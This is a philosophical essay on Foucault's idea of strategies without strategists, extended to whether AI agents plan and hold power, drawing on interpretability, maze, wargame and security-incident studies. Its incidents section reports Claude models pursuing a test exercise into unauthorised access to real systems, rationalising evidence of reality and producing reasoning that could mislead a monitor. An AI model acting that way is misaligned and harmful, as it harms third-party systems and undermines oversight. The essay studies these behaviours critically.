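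Patton (1989), in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom*, notes that Taylor agreed with Foucault that people can exercise power without consciously intending to. But Taylor required a human target, someone on whom power imposes something. So he could accept that nobody meant to keep the workers of France in their place, provided that somebody could explain how they came to be kept there.

Dreyfus and Rabinow (1982) write in *Michel Foucault* that there is a push towards an objective "but no one is pushing", which comes close to what Taylor found unsatisfactory. Taken literally, this is wrong about Mulhouse, where a great many people were pushing. On the next page they give a better explanation, attributing the direction of the whole to petty calculations, clashes of wills and the meshing of minor interests. This explains the direction through purposes, but only in very general terms.

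Taylor's demand seems fair, and the best reply is to meet it case by case. The history of Mulhouse meets it, because someone had a reason for every step, from the landlord who wanted his rent early to the chamber of commerce that passed on a good idea. The history of the doctors and magistrates also meets it, if we accept Foucault's account of their problems. His explanation of how prisons produced delinquents and how others then used those delinquents does too. It is much less clear that he explained why the prison lasted.

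### Is this functionalism?

Functionalist sociologists explain an institution by what it contributes to a larger social system, much as biologists explain the heart by what it contributes to the body. But an institution's usefulness doesn't show how it came to exist or why it persists. Brenner (1994), in *Foucault's new functionalism*, argues that Foucault practised a version of functionalism. In Brenner's reconstruction, an "urgent need" is a functional requirement, tactics are the functions that satisfy it, and an apparatus forms when a cluster of tactics serves the same targets.

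Brenner grants that Foucault differs a good deal from older functionalists such as Talcott Parsons, who described societies as systems that return to equilibrium. The needs Foucault describes belong to particular historical situations rather than to every society, and he finds them in the same conflicts in which people respond to them. Brenner does point out one lapse, a sentence in *Discipline and Punish* where Foucault claims that every system of power faces the problem of ordering large numbers of people.

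The charge is most serious for Foucault's account of the prison. *Discipline and Punish* held that the prison had survived its failure to reduce crime because it carried out precise functions, such as sorting illegal acts into kinds and making some of them useful. Brenner calls this a textbook functionalist explanation and cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who thought that people who argue this way assume every institution has a function that explains its presence, and tend to treat each detail as "part of a vast design for oppression". The criticism is awkward for Foucault because he had worked hard to explain power without a designer.

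Brenner worries that the difference between power and resistance begins to disappear in Foucault's account. If resistance is whatever obstructs the apparatus, it is hard to say what would count as resistance, because Foucault found that even delinquency, which the prison is supposed to prevent, served the apparatus. Brenner attributes the problem to a functional description that leaves out the projects and experiences of the people concerned.

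Twelve years earlier, Dreyfus and Rabinow had denied that Foucault was offering "a new form of functionalism", arguing that his system is not in equilibrium and has no built-in tendency to stability. This argument doesn't help much against Brenner, who agrees that the system is not in equilibrium. Strategic completion gives a better defence. The people who profited from delinquents came later and were not the people who had promoted prisons, so Foucault doesn't explain the prison's origin by a benefit that nobody had foreseen.

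To explain the prison's survival by the usefulness of delinquents, a historian would have to show how that benefit kept the prison going. Perhaps police chiefs who relied on informers defended the prison against reformers, or perhaps governments found delinquents so convenient that they lost interest in alternatives. Foucault's remarks in the interview establish neither. Inertia could also explain the prison's survival, as could the lack of any other punishment that the public would accept. Brenner's criticism holds on this point. It is weaker against the Mulhouse case, in which the people who benefited from a measure were often the ones who could repeat it.

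### Hidden elites and unnamed opponents

Another complaint is that describing strategies as anonymous protects the people who run things. Carrigan (2014) argues that Foucauldian analysis, at its worst, mystifies power by obscuring the deliberate strategies of groups with interests to defend. He wants any account of how people are governed to include elites, though he doesn't think they plan everything in private at Davos or fully understand themselves.

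Foucault's theory leaves room for deliberate planning. He told Millot that a class becomes and remains dominant partly through "actual pre-meditated tactics". But in advice on method that Golob quotes, he told an audience in 1976 not to ask why certain people want to dominate or what their overall strategy is. Someone studying Mulhouse who took this literally would overlook the industrial society and Jean Dollfus. It is better to look for planners and then find out how far their plans reached.

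The opposite mistake is to assume that whoever gained from a technique must have designed it for that purpose. Dreyfus and Rabinow report Foucault's view that the bourgeoisie first applied its strict concern with health, sex and confession to its own members, and extended it to workers only towards the end of the century. A group that begins by policing itself probably isn't carrying out a plan to subdue another. This argument doesn't cover the debts and tied housing at Mulhouse, which employers aimed at workers from the start.

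In the interview, Jacques-Alain Miller said that if there are struggles, one has to ask who is struggling and against whom, so one can't escape the question of the subject, or subjects. Foucault admitted that this was preoccupying him and that he was not too sure of the answer. He complained that Marxists, with the possible exception of Trotsky, talk constantly about class struggle but hardly ever say what they mean by struggle. His own hypothesis was that everyone fights everyone else, and that something in each of us also fights something else in us. On this view, there are no ready-made opponents such as the proletariat and the bourgeoisie. Miller asked whether individuals were then the basic units, joined in coalitions that might or might not last. Foucault said yes, individuals or even "sub-individuals".

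This is too general to be of much use. The claim that everybody fights everybody is as true of Mulhouse as of any other town, and it doesn't explain why the tactics there pointed in one direction. Judith Butler takes up the same question in *Bodies and power, revisited*. With a passage from *Discipline and Punish* in mind, Butler locates both the hold of power on people and their struggle against it in power itself, "conceived as strategy". On this reading, resistance doesn't come from some fixed inner trait of those who resist, but a historian learns even less from it about who the opponents were.

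A more modest answer is to name the opponents in each case, without supposing that they existed as organised classes beforehand or that either side had the final pattern in mind. At Mulhouse, employers faced workers who kept leaving. Foucault hardly mentions what the workers did, yet their leaving set the whole process in motion, and the employers' later measures make sense as responses to it. The doctors and magistrates were rivals who settled for an alliance. Miller wanted to know whether there are any ultimate subjects underneath, but these explanations don't depend on the answer.

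### How to recognise a strategy without an author

The three cases suggest some features to look for elsewhere:

- **Local aims.** Many people or bodies make the moves, for reasons they can state, and none of these reasons covers the whole result.
- **Mutual support.** The tactics make one another more effective, as debt at the shop made tied housing harder to leave.
- **Correction along the way.** People notice results, copy what works and change what doesn't, and there are channels through which they can learn from one another.
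- **A need with identifiable bearers.** The pattern serves some objective, and one can say whose problem it solves and how their response keeps the pattern going.
- **Later uses.** People often exploit effects that nobody had wanted, and the new uses become part of the pattern.
- **No author after a proper search.** Planned campaigns can show all the other features, so this one decides the matter.

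## What makes something a strategist, and whether AI agents qualify

The employers, doctors and police in Foucault's cases all had plans, but none of their plans covered the whole pattern. To find out whether an AI agent can plan in the same way, or on a larger scale, we need a test for strategists that doesn't assume they are human, and Foucault supplied most of the material for one.

Near the end of *The Subject and Power*, Foucault observed that people use the word "strategy" in three ways. It can refer to the means someone chooses to reach an end. It can also refer to how a player acts based on what he thinks the others will do and expect of him. Finally, it can refer to the procedures for winning a confrontation by depriving the opponent of the means to fight, so that he gives up. All three meanings apply at once in a war or a game of chess, but Foucault considered this a special case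 and wanted to distinguish them elsewhere.

Foucault's own definition of a strategy of power is based on means and ends, and covers all the means that make power effective or keep it going. He describes strategy in this sense as "rationality functioning to arrive at an objective", and leaves open whose rationality it is. That makes it easier to see how a strategy could lack a strategist than it is with the other two meanings, which require someone who forms expectations or fights.

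The three meanings suggest three requirements for being a strategist. To choose means, a strategist must represent a **goal** in some form, so that it can compare courses of action. To act on expectations, it must **anticipate** what other agents will do and, ideally, what they expect it to do. In a confrontation, an opponent tries to spoil the plan, so the strategist must also **adjust** to the opponent's moves, though it doesn't have to win.

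A strategist doesn't need to be conscious either. A general who turned out to feel nothing would still have outflanked the enemy. A strategist also doesn't need to be answerable to others, as a subject in Foucault's sense is. Conversely, a pupil whose teachers describe her as "persistently late" in their reports is a subject even if she has never planned anything.

All three abilities come in degrees. Strategists also differ in span (how long they keep pursuing a goal) and scope (how much of the world their aims cover). Someone who organises a surprise party has a short span of about a week and a narrow scope of one living room.

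### A thermostat, a chess engine and a company

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set temperature and switches the heating on or off. We could call the setting a goal, but the device has hardly any ways to pursue it and doesn't anticipate what anyone will do. If someone opens a window to counteract the heating, the thermostat responds exactly as it would to a cold night.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similar view of a motion-sensitive light switch. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing one's surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has these capacities only to a low degree, but they see little reason to deny it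 some agency. It could improve on all seven and still not be a strategist, because it has no opponent making countermoves. Chai and Railton list understanding other minds separately, as one of the further capacities of more sophisticated agents.

A chess engine does face countermoves. A conventional engine scores positions, searches through possible moves and replies, and picks the move that leaves it in the best position against the strongest reply. After the opponent moves, it searches again. That satisfies all three criteria, though only within chess. Its anticipation is somewhat limited because it normally assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as it does, so it won't set a trap that only a nervous player would fall into. AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, found moves that no human had shown it. A program's plans therefore needn't come from its programmers,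 although AlphaZero's aim of winning did.

A company can be a strategist with a much wider scope, even though it is not a human being. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that an organised group can be an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals and acts on both in a reasonably coherent way. It is harder to see why this amounts to more than the agency of the members. Suppose three directors agree to enter a new market only if demand is strong and their main rival will keep its prices up. Anna believes both. Ben believes that demand is strong but expects a price war. Carla expects the rival to keep its prices up but thinks demand is weak. A majority then believes that demand is strong, and a majority believes that the rival will keep its prices up, but a majority opposes entering the market.

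A board that counted votes on every question would contradict itself. It might instead vote only on the two conditions for entering a market and base its decision on the results. The company would then enter the market even though two of its three directors wanted to stay out. The plan belongs to the company, even though most of the people who made it disagree with it. Companies also hire people to anticipate competitors, and some companies keep adjusting their plans for a century.

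Foucault's account allows for strategists of this sort. He wrote of "individual or collective subjects", and his example of the Catholic Church after the Council of Trent involves an institution that planned across a continent. Strategists that aren't individual humans are therefore centuries older than AI. Anyone who thinks such a strategist is enough to refute Foucault has to explain why the Church and the big trading companies hadn't already refuted him. AI agents differ from companies in a way that may matter. A company acts through people who can stall, leak the plan or resign, while an AI agent can take many of its steps without relying on such people.

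### Predicting a system or looking inside it

We can readily say that a company has goals, because its directors can write them down, but philosophers disagree about what it means for a machine to have a goal. Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive of the well-known answers. We can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics, from the design of its program, or by asking what a sensible player who wanted to win would do in its position. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance. He thought that if it reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires.

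*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this kind of view to language models. The view is roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition, unlike apples. Language models seem to meet it in at least some cases, such as when they use a new name to refer to something, because their intentions explain this more easily than the details of their circuitry do. Joe Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner is close to this position, since it allows any internal workings that support the same predictions.

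Other philosophers require the goal to exist inside the system and help cause its behaviour. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation in a gigantic table and looks up the next one. It would talk intelligently, although only its programmers had done any thinking. Real chess programs can do something similar for positions with seven pieces or fewer, by looking up the perfect move in a precomputed table. A human opponent would do well to treat the table as a brilliant strategist, even though it does not look ahead during the game.

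The intentional stance is also hard to apply to language models in practice. We usually know what a dog wants, so if it ignores unattended food, we can infer that it hasn't noticed the food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. If an agent deletes the wrong file, we can't tell from that alone whether it meant to destroy that file or mistook it for another.

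One way to test whether a system is aiming at an outcome is to secure that outcome in advance and see whether the system still works towards it. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), GPT-4 tells a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends chewing an aspirin. Getting help to the user therefore seems to have been an aim of the original answer. In another example, GPT-4 has to get a user to say "banana". It hints at a long yellow fruit, keeps trying if the user suggests an apple, and stops once the user has said the word.

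This is better evidence than a plausible story told afterwards, because it tests what the behaviour depends on. But it doesn't show whether that dependence comes from a collection of habits or from a goal the system can use to plan. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations, where habits are likely to fail sooner.

### Rhymes and accountants

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it sometimes looks further ahead than the next token. Given a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit"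 instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that this counted as planning because the word "rabbit" had influenced the line before appearing in it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to prepare the text leading up to it (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the model's internal activity isn't enough, because the output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable, even though the program doesn't plan.

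One study tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on simple sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only if the model is already planning to say "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest was reliably right when the answer was "an". When a model succeeded, it was following a real plan, two words long. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in those cases, and boosting them to five times their usual strength often corrected models that had failed.

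Longer plans were much harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines of couplets, and the largest completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. They then altered the features at the end of the first line to represent a different rhyme, and the larger models switched to it roughly 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme did not prepare for it. The models were as likely to reach it from the original line as from the altered one. They apparently represented the rhyme in advance but wrote most of the line without using it.

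Other studies find somewhat more evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) also requires both forward and backward planning, and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds information about the upcoming rhyme concentrated around the line break, and the signal at the break itself emerges in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. This result comes from reading internal activity, so on its own it does not meet the stricter standard. The studies agree more about scale than about how much planning models do, and the agents that firms now use probably run on far larger models than any of these.

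Besides any hidden planning, agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, and relying on written reasoning doesn't disqualify them as strategists. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when their training exposes them to the consequences of their own earlier choices, as some reinforcement learning does.

### Keeping to a goal

Completing a rhyme is a modest goal that lasts only until the end of the line. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a goal that takes many steps to reach. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mazes drawn as text and asked it to walk to a marked square, one step at a time. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 mazes, which varied in size and density.

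The agent made more mistakes in harder mazes, but it did equally well when the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze or swapped the start with the finish, so it seems to have responded to the task and not to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the instructions.

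They also trained small classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best recovered about 70% to 75% of the squares, placing the agent and the goal roughly correctly but the walls only vaguely. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Many of the errors therefore look like attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map of the maze.

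The evidence for a stored route is weaker. After the model had reasoned, a decoder predicted its next move correctly about 66% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. For a sequence of five moves, the decoder's best accuracy was 7.3%, against about 0.1%. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because moves along a corridor usually continue in the same direction. Changing the internal activity at a single layer also did not change the agent's behaviour, so Arghal and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of its moves.

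### Other players

The maze has no other players, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested anticipation directly by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose what to do. Both sides moved at once, so neither could wait and react.

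The forecasts of opponents' moves were often good. In games without a deadline, Claude's were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Some of the reasoning has the nested form that Foucault described, in which a player considers what others expect of it. One model wrote, "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit." Claude did what it said it would 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis approached nuclear use, most of its actions went further than it had announced.

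These expectations failed when games had deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back, but won six of its eight games with deadlines. In two deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. The models also adjusted only within limits. In 21 games, none of them chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing.

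Payne probably reads too much cunning into some of this. In the most dramatic game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then struck, which Payne describes as exploiting that reputation. But by Payne's account, GPT-5.2 openly announced a large nuclear campaign on the last turn and chose that same action, which a random accident built into the simulation then raised to total war. The procedure also required a forecast on every turn, so the games show that these models can anticipate an opponent when asked, but are weaker evidence of how often they do so unasked.

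*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) extends the idea to governments that let AI models guide their foreign policy. Drawing partly on scenarios played through with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, Mazarr hypothesises that strategy would become continuous and very fast, with agents trading dozens of moves a day and constantly probing for an advantage. Models that identified the danger of escalation could still escalate through a series of moves and countermoves. Officials might be afraid to step in and could lose control of the contest.

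Mazarr rightly calls the evidence anecdotal, but the hypotheses identify a way in which an AI strategist could matter without being especially clever. A committee may struggle to keep up with a mediocre player that makes moves much faster than it can. The spiral Mazarr describes could also happen without any of the players wanting it.

### Four security incidents

Games don't show what agents do when their actions have real effects. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

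The models kept pursuing their assigned exercise through runs of about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and at least one got around a series of obstacles. Anthropic identified two faults: recklessness, which meant a willingness to continue even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence that its surroundings were real in whatever way let it continue.

Anthropic's investigators checked this by restarting the most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5, from various points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later reconstruction of the situation, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

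The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to conceal actions and no coordination between agents. Each run involved a single agent, unlike the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. These incidents are therefore good evidence that the agents persist and adjust, but very little evidence that they anticipate other people. There were two hints that they might. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answers. Its written reasoning would also have persuaded one of Anthropic's monitoring systems that nothing real was at stake, but the model apparently used the same reasoning to justify carrying on, so it may not have been trying to deceive the monitor.

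Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to examine the incidents too. It also corrected itself on a point that matters for the intentional stance. In July it said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

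### What the sceptics object to

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think researchers have made this kind of mistake before. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes and were delighted when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing, and that many of Nim's longer "sentences" were repeated demands for food.

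Summerfield and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute, find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They criticize its striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and excessive talk of what models "want" or "understand". One study of cheating at chess, for example, counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they might just have been bad moves. They also suggest repeating experiments with a harmless story. If a model wavers as much over contradictory instructions about desserts as over contradictory instructions about shutting down, the shutdown result is weaker evidence of scheming.

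This criticism applies to some of the studies above more than others. It hardly affects the maze experiment, which has plenty of controls (Mario Giulianelli, one of the critics, later led it), and Anthropic's altered reruns partly answer it. Payne's games are more vulnerable because the models played leaders, one of them with a taste for risk, in a scenario loosely modelled on the Cold War, and their training data surely contains many stories about such people. It would be useful to know whether the same models bluff as much in a different setting, such as running competing small businesses.

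Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a lasting character from one performance, but a weaker reason to deny that the system is a strategist during it. Someone who plays chess in the role of a ruthless attacker still has to find the moves, and an agent that is playing a role can still damage a real computer system. The role-play objection therefore mainly limits how long-lasting and how broad we can take an agent's goals to be.

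In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle raise a more basic objection. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, depending on the observer, the situation and who will be held responsible. It is not a property that an individual system has to a greater or lesser degree. They conclude that researchers should study how something comes to count as an agent. They also reject the view, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, that anything that makes a difference is an agent, because it would include a door closer and tell us little about power or responsibility. They suspect that talk of increasingly "agentic" models suits companies that might later want to blame the model.

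Their account works well for responsibility, but what they call agency is closer to Foucault's subject than to a strategist. A chess engine can beat people just as easily whether or not they think it has intentions. Their objection does make it harder to say whose plan an AI agent is following, though. The goal in the maze came from the researchers' instructions, and the goal in the security tests from the exercise. Chai and Railton likewise note that people still set most AI agents' final goals, while the agents work out the intermediate ones. We could reasonably attribute the resulting plan to the model, to the model together with its tools, or to the organisation that started it running.

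An agent can be a strategist even if someone else set its goal. Generals usually get their war aims from a government, and they still count as strategists. But if people set a machine's goal, looking only at the machine may give a misleading idea of how far the planning extends.

### How much of a strategist

Current AI agents meet the goal criterion fairly well, at least for goals that somebody gives them. In both the maze and the security tests, agents returned to the task after setbacks, though useless keys sometimes distracted them. Agents can also adjust their means for hours at a time, although Payne's models never did so by giving something up. Anticipation is the least certain of the three criteria. In a structured game, the models forecast their opponents' behaviour quite accurately but missed the change that mattered most, and there is less evidence of how well they anticipate people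 outside a game.

The longest span in this evidence is about 34 hours of active work. This is a lower limit, since the tests weren't designed to measure how long agents would keep going, and agents with lasting memory might continue for much longer. Still, 34 hours is short compared with the decades over which a company or a church can adjust a policy.

The larger gap is in the scope of the agents' plans. Their goals were a rhyme, a square in a maze, victory in an imaginary crisis or the solution to a security exercise. Some of the plans were good enough to make the agents strategists by any reasonable version of the criteria, and some did real harm. But none was close in scope to the pattern that grew out of Mulhouse, so in Foucault's terms they are tactics.

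## Whether an AI system can take part in a power relation

Foucault was analysing relations between people, so an AI agent could be a skilled strategist and still fall outside his analysis. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to let a flat. He tells it the lowest rent he will accept and leaves the rest to it. The agent offers an applicant, Marta, £30 a month off the rent if she signs a two-year lease by six o'clock. Marta then gets an agent of her own, and the two agents settle the remaining terms. Here a person directs an agent, an agent steers a person, and one agent acts on another. Foucault's definitions fit some of these relations much better than others.

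### Power, capacity and communication

In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault distinguished three kinds of relation that usually occur together. Capacity is people's ability to "modify, use, consume, or destroy" things, with their bodies or with instruments. Communication conveys information through language or other signs. Power relations hold between individuals or groups, and Foucault thought it made sense to speak of mechanisms of power only if "certain persons exercise power over others". A landlord uses a capacity when he repairs a lock. If he writes to a tenant about her overdue rent and the letter gets her to pay, he has both communicated and exercised power.

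People exercise power by acting upon the actions of others, as with the school timetable. They can tempt others, make a course of action easier or harder and, at the extreme, forbid it, but the other party has to remain "a person who acts" throughout. Foucault therefore thought that people can exercise power only over "free subjects", meaning individuals or groups with several ways of behaving open to them. Marta is free in this sense even if she can't afford any other flat in town, because she can haggle, keep quiet about her cat or stay with her sister.

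Capacity and power therefore differ in whether they are exercised over things or people. The landlord has a capacity over his software, but the software can't have a capacity, in Foucault's sense, over Marta, because she isn't a thing. Foucault had no name for what a thing might do to a person on its own.

### What Foucault required of the one who acts

The 1982 essay requires the person acted upon to be a free subject, but it sets no matching condition for the one who acts. Foucault assumed the one who acts would be a person, as when he wrote of "the government of men by other men", but he didn't argue for this restriction.

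Foucault came closer to stating a condition in a January 1984 interview, translated in the collection *Ethics*, where he said that power relations require "at least a certain degree of freedom on both sides". But his reason, that no power relation would remain if one person became the other's thing, explains only why the weaker party must be free.

The French original, reprinted in the Ministère de l'éducation nationale's *De la critique des conceptions classiques du pouvoir* (2016), a selection of texts for a philosophy seminar, differs slightly from the English. Foucault requires a certain form of freedom, not a degree, and describes a relation in which one party "veut essayer" (wants to try) to direct the other's conduct. The English translator left out the wanting and turned "l'un" ("the one") into "one person". In the French, then, the party who acts must want something, but Foucault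 doesn't repeat that this party must be a person, although he introduces the whole remark as about human relationships. An agent with a goal and several ways to reach it might meet this condition, at least for anyone who accepts that machines can want things.

Foucault had required much less in *Discipline and Punish*. A passage that is also in the ministry's selection discusses the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell without being visible to the prisoners. Foucault wrote that it hardly matters who exercises power there, and that if the director is away, his family, friends, visitors or even servants can run it. An AI agent could probably do the job at least as well as a visitor. But Foucault was describing one arrangement, not defining power in general, and all the substitutes he listed were human.

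Foucault also did not rely on a rich idea of human nature. In the 1984 interview, he called the subject a form and not a substance, and said that people relate to themselves differently when they vote than when they pursue a sexual relationship. Patton (1992), in *Le sujet de pouvoir chez Foucault*, argued that Foucault presupposed only a "thin" subject, meaning human material that is able to be or do certain things. This definition gives few grounds for excluding a machine, other than that it is not human.

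### An agent steers a tenant

Marta meets Foucault's condition for the person acted upon, because the agent's deadline affects what she is likely to do but she can still refuse. It is less clear whether the agent is exercising power or merely carrying out the landlord's wishes.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes the power to do things from power over someone. One party has power over another if it can get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. It can affect how their life goes, change their options, or influence their beliefs and desires. The letting agent can do all of this. It can reject Marta's application, let the discount expire at six, or mention other applicants, real or invented.

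Lazar also gives a rough test of whether a computer system has power over a person. The system must be able to affect the person substantially and to do otherwise, and no other agent may have effective control of it. A program that applies fixed rules fails the test, and Marta would then be subject to whoever installed it. A system might pass if it learned how to behave and works too fast, and on too large a scale, for its owners to control. Lazar thinks having power requires much less than moral agency or consciousness, and regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

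That seems hasty, because effective control comes in degrees and can vary from one decision to the next. If the agent won't go below £1,100, the landlord is exercising power over Marta, because the landlord chose that figure. But if the agent came up with the six o'clock deadline itself, in one of two hundred conversations that the landlord will never read, the deadline is more plausibly the agent's own exercise of power. Both could easily happen in the same conversation.

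Lazar points out that a small effect on each of many people can add up to a great deal of power. An agent that gets 10,000 tenants to pay £15 more a month moves £150,000 a month from them to their landlords, though few of them would feel coerced.

Marta's weak position also depends on things that neither she nor the agent caused, such as a housing shortage and the way lenders score people. Lazar would attribute these to social structures, which are lasting networks of roles, incentives and norms that generally emerge from many people's interactions and reliably affect what happens to others. Lazar leaves open whether structures can be said to have power, but uses the word only for agents. Structures still matter a great deal on this account because they often determine who has power over whom.

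In Lazar's terms, many of Foucault's authorless strategies would count as structures. An AI agent could therefore have power over tenants without having created the conditions that make them weak, though it might reproduce those conditions. Lazar suggests that language models in particular may encode social structures in ways that give some people power over others. An AI letting agent trained on old tenancy records might keep asking the same sorts of people for larger deposits, even if the landlord never wanted that.

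### Is the agent only a relay?

According to the relay view, an AI system only transmits the power of the people who design, own or use it. Foucault gave this view some support when he set out what a researcher should establish about any power relation. He listed the aims of those who act on others separately from the means they use, such as weapons, words, economic inequality and surveillance, "with or without the technological means to put all these things into action". An AI letting agent would seem to count as one of the means, as a filing cabinet would.

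But in a lecture of 14 January 1976, which the Ministère de l'éducation nationale excerpts, Foucault also described the individual as both an effect of power and its relay, since power passes through the individuals it has formed. He added in the same course that individuals are in a position "to both submit to and exercise this power". A teacher who enforces a timetable she didn't write is a relay in this sense, and she certainly takes part in a power relation.

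Calling the agent a relay therefore excludes it from the power relation only if the agent adds nothing of its own. A program that sends every applicant the same price list adds nothing, but an agent that works out for itself what will make Marta hurry does add something. The relay view does explain who gets the rent, which an account of the agent alone would miss.

### A landlord directs an agent

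When the landlord directs his agent, he is dealing with software that he can edit, copy, restart or delete. These abilities look very much like Foucault's capacity over things. In the 1984 interview, Foucault said that even someone under another's "total power" must still be able to kill himself, jump out of the window or kill the other person. An agent that deleted itself, however, could be restored from a copy within minutes. But the landlord gives many of his orders in ordinary sentences that he could equally send to a human letting clerk, and the agent can respond in various ways, including some he won't like, such as refusing to write a misleading advertisement.

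Ayala argues that people can have power over generative AI and that it resists them. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Foucault recommended using resistance as the way into a study of power. Anyone who thinks there are power relations with machines should therefore look for resistance by machines.
2. Foucault also taught that the divisions people make in their ways of speaking have a history and are bound up with power. Ayala applies this to Foucault's own division between power and capacity, and compares it to speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species. Noticing that humans differ from other animals is harmless, but using the difference to justify excluding them is not. For Ayala, excluding the non-human from power relations is itself an exercise of power.
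3. People's ordinary relation to machines is one of use, and things can resist use. The philosopher Martin Heidegger described three ways in which this happens: a tool may be broken, missing or in the way.
4. Generative AI has a fourth way, which Ayala calls "oblique generativity". The system works properly and gives a relevant answer, but the answer exceeds or departs from what the user asked for.
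5. To exercise power is to structure what others may do. A user who accepts only an exact match to the request restricts what the system may generate. When its output departs from the request, the user has to reword it or a programmer has to change the settings. The output then does what resistance does in Foucault's account.

Therefore, not every use of AI is a power relation. Someone who enjoys the odd results isn't exercising power over the system, so there is nothing for it to resist. Ayala also thinks the restriction begins long before anyone types a request, because companies build these systems to give useful and profitable answers. Ayala calls this wider form of power "datapolitics", which treats the behaviour of both people and AI systems as probabilities that others can predict and adjust.

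The fourth step has a technical basis. A language model gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. The probability of a token with score $z_i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a number that the operator can often set. Suppose the letting agent has written "The rent is" and only two words can follow: "fixed", with a score of 2, and "negotiable", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "negotiable" about 27% of the time. At 0.5 this falls to 12%, and at 2 it rises to 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent always writes "fixed".

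Ayala thinks generative AI needs a moderate temperature, because its answers become predictable if the temperature is too low and irrelevant if it is too high. But even at a temperature of zero, a model can answer a question that nobody has asked before. It can also misunderstand the landlord in the same way every time. So randomness explains only some of the cases in which a system departs from what its user asked for.

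### From unpredictability to resistance

Ayala's claim about exclusion is weaker than it looks, because a distinction may have served the powerful and still be a good one. The comparison with animals also depends on animals having interests that people ignore. Ayala attributes neither consciousness nor intention to the machine, so it is hard to say what the machine loses when theorists exclude it.

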